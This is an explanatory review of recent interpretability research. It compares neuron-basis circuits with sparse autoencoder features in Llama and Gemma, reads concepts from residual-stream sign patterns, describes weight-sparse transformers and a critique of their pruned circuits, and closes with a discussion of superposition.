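For some tasks, we can describe what a language model is doing about as compactly using individual neurons as using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Using neurons requires no extra training, and they don't change with a random seed. But a task that uses few neurons may share them with many other tasks, so this finding is compatible with superposition.

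Most researchers who traced circuits had given up on neurons because so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons looked worse than they are because of where in the MLP researchers measured them and how they decided which neurons mattered.

### Where to measure a neuron

Arora and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They paired each sentence with another whose subject differed in grammatical number. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

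Let m be the score (logit) of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. Two measures compare the circuit with the whole model:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means with every candidate component set to its average over a dataset. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with nothing. If m is 4.6 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If m is 1.2 with only the circuit removed, its completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, which means that the rest of the model can't do the task.

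Earlier comparisons with SAEs had measured the MLP's output after its output projection, which mixes the contributions of different neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and writes to the residual stream along (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its contribution is (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5). A circuit can include this contribution by keeping one number before the projection, but it has to keep four afterward. In Llama, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and each one mixes contributions from 14,336 neurons.

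When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before the output projection, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They found similar results in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. This fits the earlier point that the nonlinearity privileges individual neurons, since the output projection removes that advantage.

### Choosing the neurons

The model has about 459,000 neurons, too many to test every combination, so researchers estimate how much each neuron affects m and put the highest-scoring ones in the circuit. Integrated gradients, a common method, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original one. It averages the gradient of m over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. With this method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

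The researchers then tried another method, RelP, which takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model:

score = (change in the neuron's activation) × (gradient of m in the simplified copy)

The copy fixes the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their values for the given sentence. It also simplifies Llama's neurons, each of which multiplies two quantities computed from the stream, after one of them passes through a nonlinearity. RelP treats the effect of this nonlinearity as a constant and halves the gradient through the multiplication. Without the halving, it would count the product twice. For example, if the two quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12.

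With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of those in the model, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as SAE features. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two neurons. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose the circuits and tested them in the original model.

Neurons also represent the activations exactly, whereas an SAE reconstructs them with some error. In this comparison, an SAE circuit could include that error as an extra component, although nobody can interpret it.

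A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. The circuits also cover only the MLPs, not the attention heads that carry information about the subject to the verb's position.

Some of the neurons have roles that make sense for the task. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers. One of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the final layers, including one that fires before forms of "be" in several languages. We would expect this order if the model first detects whether the subject is singular or plural and then uses that to predict the verb.

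### From Dallas to Austin

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 also used learned features to trace how it answers a question about state capitals. Arora and colleagues repeated this with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.

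They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were especially informative. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying the name of a capital and one for saying "Austin". The groups matched those in the Claude study.

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each one by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. They also tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 such questions. On most of them, changing only this neuron's activation could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

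This is good evidence that a few neurons can control one step of the reasoning. It is weaker evidence for the complete account, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a separate multiplier for each group. The other 234 neurons might do something that doesn't fit the six groups.

### Reading concepts from signs

The residual stream is a harder case, because the design of a transformer gives no reason for its coordinates to mean anything. Nalagatla (2026), in *Bag of Dims*, claims that they are readable all the same, and that their signs alone carry most of the meaning. Nalagatla, who works at Amazon Web Services, finds a concept as follows:

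1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own, and record which coordinates are positive and which are negative.
2. Choose up to 50 example tokens for the concept, such as names of animals.
3. Find the coordinates whose signs best separate the examples from the rest of the vocabulary, and note the usual sign of each.
4. Score a new token by the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign.

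If the expected signs for "animal" were +, +, −, +, − and a token had +, +, −, −, −, the token would score 0.8. Real concepts typically use dozens of coordinates.

To test how much information the signs alone contain, Nalagatla replaced each coordinate of the final vector with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and used the output matrix to predict the next token from the result. Across four models, the token originally ranked first stayed in the top five on 56 to 94 per cent of 200 prompts and stayed first on 37 to 65 per cent.

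Nalagatla also compared sign patterns with a published SAE for Google's Gemma 3 4B. On single tokens, the sign patterns separated 153 concepts from other vocabulary with an average AUC of 0.990, against 0.971 for the SAE's best direction. That comparison favours the signs, because a typical pattern combined 41 coordinates while the SAE could use only one direction. A second test used both kinds of feature to classify documents, for example by topic or language. The sign patterns for this test came from the model's output matrix alone. Average accuracy depended on how many features the classifier could use:

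| Features used | Sign patterns | SAE directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| 20 | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| 50 | 94.6% | 94.4% |

A third test removed features for one class and checked whether this damaged the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. The SAE did better with one or two features removed, the two methods were about equal with 5 to 20, and the sign patterns did better with 50. For these purposes, the sign patterns come close to a trained SAE without any training. They could be useful even if the coordinates aren't special.

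### Would random axes work as well?

Showing that the coordinates are special would require rotating the residual stream at random and repeating the analysis. Nalagatla reports several controls, but not this one. In one control, concepts were much harder to find in models with random weights, so training matters. In another, shuffling the signs ruined the predictions, so it matters which sign goes with which coordinate. Neither result shows that these axes are better than others.

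There is a good reason to expect other axes to work. Take two vectors at an angle θ and a random direction r. The vectors have different signs along r only if the plane at right angles to r passes between them. In degrees, this gives

probability of the same sign = 1 − θ/180

Two vectors 60 degrees apart therefore have the same sign along about two thirds of random directions, compared with half for vectors at right angles. With 2,560 random axes, as many as Gemma's stream has coordinates, the observed share will usually be within a percentage point or two of these values. If the vectors for animal names are close together, they will have similar sign patterns in almost any basis. Nalagatla gives a version of this explanation for the concepts that remained slightly detectable in untrained models, saying that random projections preserve similarity between embeddings.

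Signs also preserve much of any single vector. If the coordinates follow a bell curve, replacing each one with its sign gives a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 to the original. Outliers lower the similarity. It is only 0.71 for the earlier example of 1,280 coordinates with one at 20, and a random rotation would raise it to about 0.80. So signs along random axes might predict tokens better than signs along the stored axes.

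Other results in the paper are open to the same doubt. A small neural network that could combine coordinates in complicated ways did no better than a linear probe at recognising concepts. This shows that a linear direction is enough, but that would also be true after rotating the axes. Nalagatla also found nearly all the concepts in the signs of attention's value vectors, which a learned matrix computes from the stream. Nalagatla interprets this as evidence that the matrix preserves the special axes, but we would expect the same result if most axes worked.

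The stored coordinates could still have an advantage, since training with Adam makes some of them unusual. The rotation test would measure how large any advantage is.

Nalagatla says that the results don't refute superposition. In a replication of the toy models, networks stored 16 or 17 features in five dimensions, and sign patterns identified 88 to 100 per cent of them, as many as reading along each feature's own direction did. Sign patterns can therefore work well in a network known to use superposition.

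Nalagatla argues that real transformers are under much less pressure to pack features together, partly because the signs of different coordinates are almost independent, sharing on average at most 0.0036 bits of information. But this measure is insensitive to modest correlations. The signs of two normally distributed coordinates with a correlation of 0.1 would share only about 0.003 bits.

Another reason is that there are more sign patterns than coordinates. Each of D coordinates can be positive, negative or irrelevant to a concept, which gives 3ᴰ − 1 patterns if we exclude the one where every coordinate is irrelevant. With one coordinate, the two patterns are "positive" and "negative", the same as the opposite pair in the toy models. Every sign pattern corresponds to a direction, so a model that used more patterns than it had coordinates would be using superposition.

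### Training a model to be readable

Developers can also train a model whose neurons are easier to understand, instead of looking for a better basis in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Then, for each of several simple tasks, they pruned away the parts of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits often contained neurons and residual-stream coordinates that matched natural concepts, with few connections between them.

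The constraint helps explain why the stream's coordinates also became readable. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave hardly any zeros in the weights, so the constraint singles out the original axes.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made a network easier to interpret but less capable, although larger networks offered a better trade-off between the two. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights. They also reported early signs that the method can help explain existing models with ordinary weights.

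### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, another researcher replicated the main results and questioned whether the pruned circuits show how the original networks work. On two of three tasks, the sparse networks again had smaller circuits than an ordinary network, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, only some of the sparse networks had smaller circuits.

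The researcher then pruned the network for a nonsense task. Given prompts of the form "when Rita went home," the network had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version, continuing with "she" or "he", took about 10. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but the original network had no reason to contain a circuit for that task.

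Components could also work differently after pruning. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the original network but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit still worked because the values left for the head to copy were close to zero everywhere except at the name. In another circuit, a component distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The most worrying test used new kinds of input. Each prompt contained two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation was the pronoun for the first name, here "him". During pruning, one name was always a man's and the other a woman's, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second. When both names had the same gender, the original network was right 81 per cent of the time, so it can't have relied only on the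 second name. Yet many of the 77 pruned circuits that did well on the familiar prompts gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these new ones. As with the bracket models, good performance on familiar inputs didn't show which rule a circuit used.

The researcher set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. The criticism also concerns the pruning and does not settle whether training with sparse weights is useful.

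The neuron circuits in Llama may be less vulnerable to this problem. Pruning searches for the components that give the best result once everything else is removed, so it can find combinations that the intact network never uses. Arora and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their estimated effect in the intact model. Their completeness score also supports the circuits, because removing only 200 neurons eliminates the model's preference for the right verb while the rest of the model runs almost normally. The faithfulness score is weaker evidence because it comes from a model in which nearly every neuron is fixed at its average. The test sentences also followed the same four patterns as the sentences used to choose the circuits, so they couldn't show whether the circuits work on other kinds of sentence.

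### Few neurons per task, many tasks per neuron

Suppose the circuits are faithful. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the model doesn't use superposition. Imagine a layer with four neurons and six features, each of which switches on a different pair of neurons. A later layer can detect the feature assigned to neurons 1 and 2 by computing

ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

where n₁ and n₂ are 1 if the neurons are on and 0 if they are off. This works perfectly when only one feature is on at a time. On a task that depends only on this feature, the circuit made up of neurons 1 and 2 would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. But each neuron serves three features, and the layer stores six features in four dimensions. With 100 neurons, the same scheme could store 4,950 features. Every circuit would still have only two neurons, and every neuron would serve 99 features.

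Training can also produce small circuits that share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a 50-neuron network to handle 100 features. A circuit for any one feature would have looked small, even though every neuron served several features.

Some neurons in Llama may represent more than one feature. The group of neurons for saying "Austin" includes one whose description is about words ending in "un". Llama's neurons can also take negative values, and one neuron in the grammar circuit is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. If "it" and the Russian words are unrelated, the neuron stores two features in opposite directions, like the pair in the toy models.

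Such descriptions can mislead, though. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributes to addition when the answer ends in 7. Its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. The neuron may simply respond to numbers that end in 7 and have no separate role in texts about presidents.

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, features could be in superposition elsewhere in the model. Each MLP in Llama writes to the residual stream along 14,336 directions, one per neuron, but the stream has only 4,096 dimensions. If each neuron represented a separate feature, the stream would have to store those features along overlapping directions.

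Counting the neurons that two circuits share doesn't show whether those neurons are in superposition. Two tasks may share a neuron because both need the same information, such as whether a noun is plural. If deleting one task's circuit makes the model worse at the other task, that is inconclusive for the same reason.

A better experiment would activate two features at once. Researchers could trace circuits for several hundred unrelated tasks in one model, leaving out neurons that are active on everything. They would then find pairs of features that share neurons and comparable pairs that don't, and write prompts in which both features of a pair are present at the same position. If unrelated features share neurons through superposition, features that share neurons should interfere with each other more than features that don't, whereas if each neuron has one meaning, the amount of interference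 should not differ.

Superposition also predicts which errors should occur. In the four-neuron example, suppose two features are on together, one represented by neurons 1 and 3 and the other by neurons 2 and 4. This turns on all four neurons, so the later layer wrongly detects the feature for neurons 1 and 2. In a language model, researchers could use the circuits to predict such false detections before running the prompts. They would need to test strong activations as well as weak ones, because the model may correct small amounts of interference.
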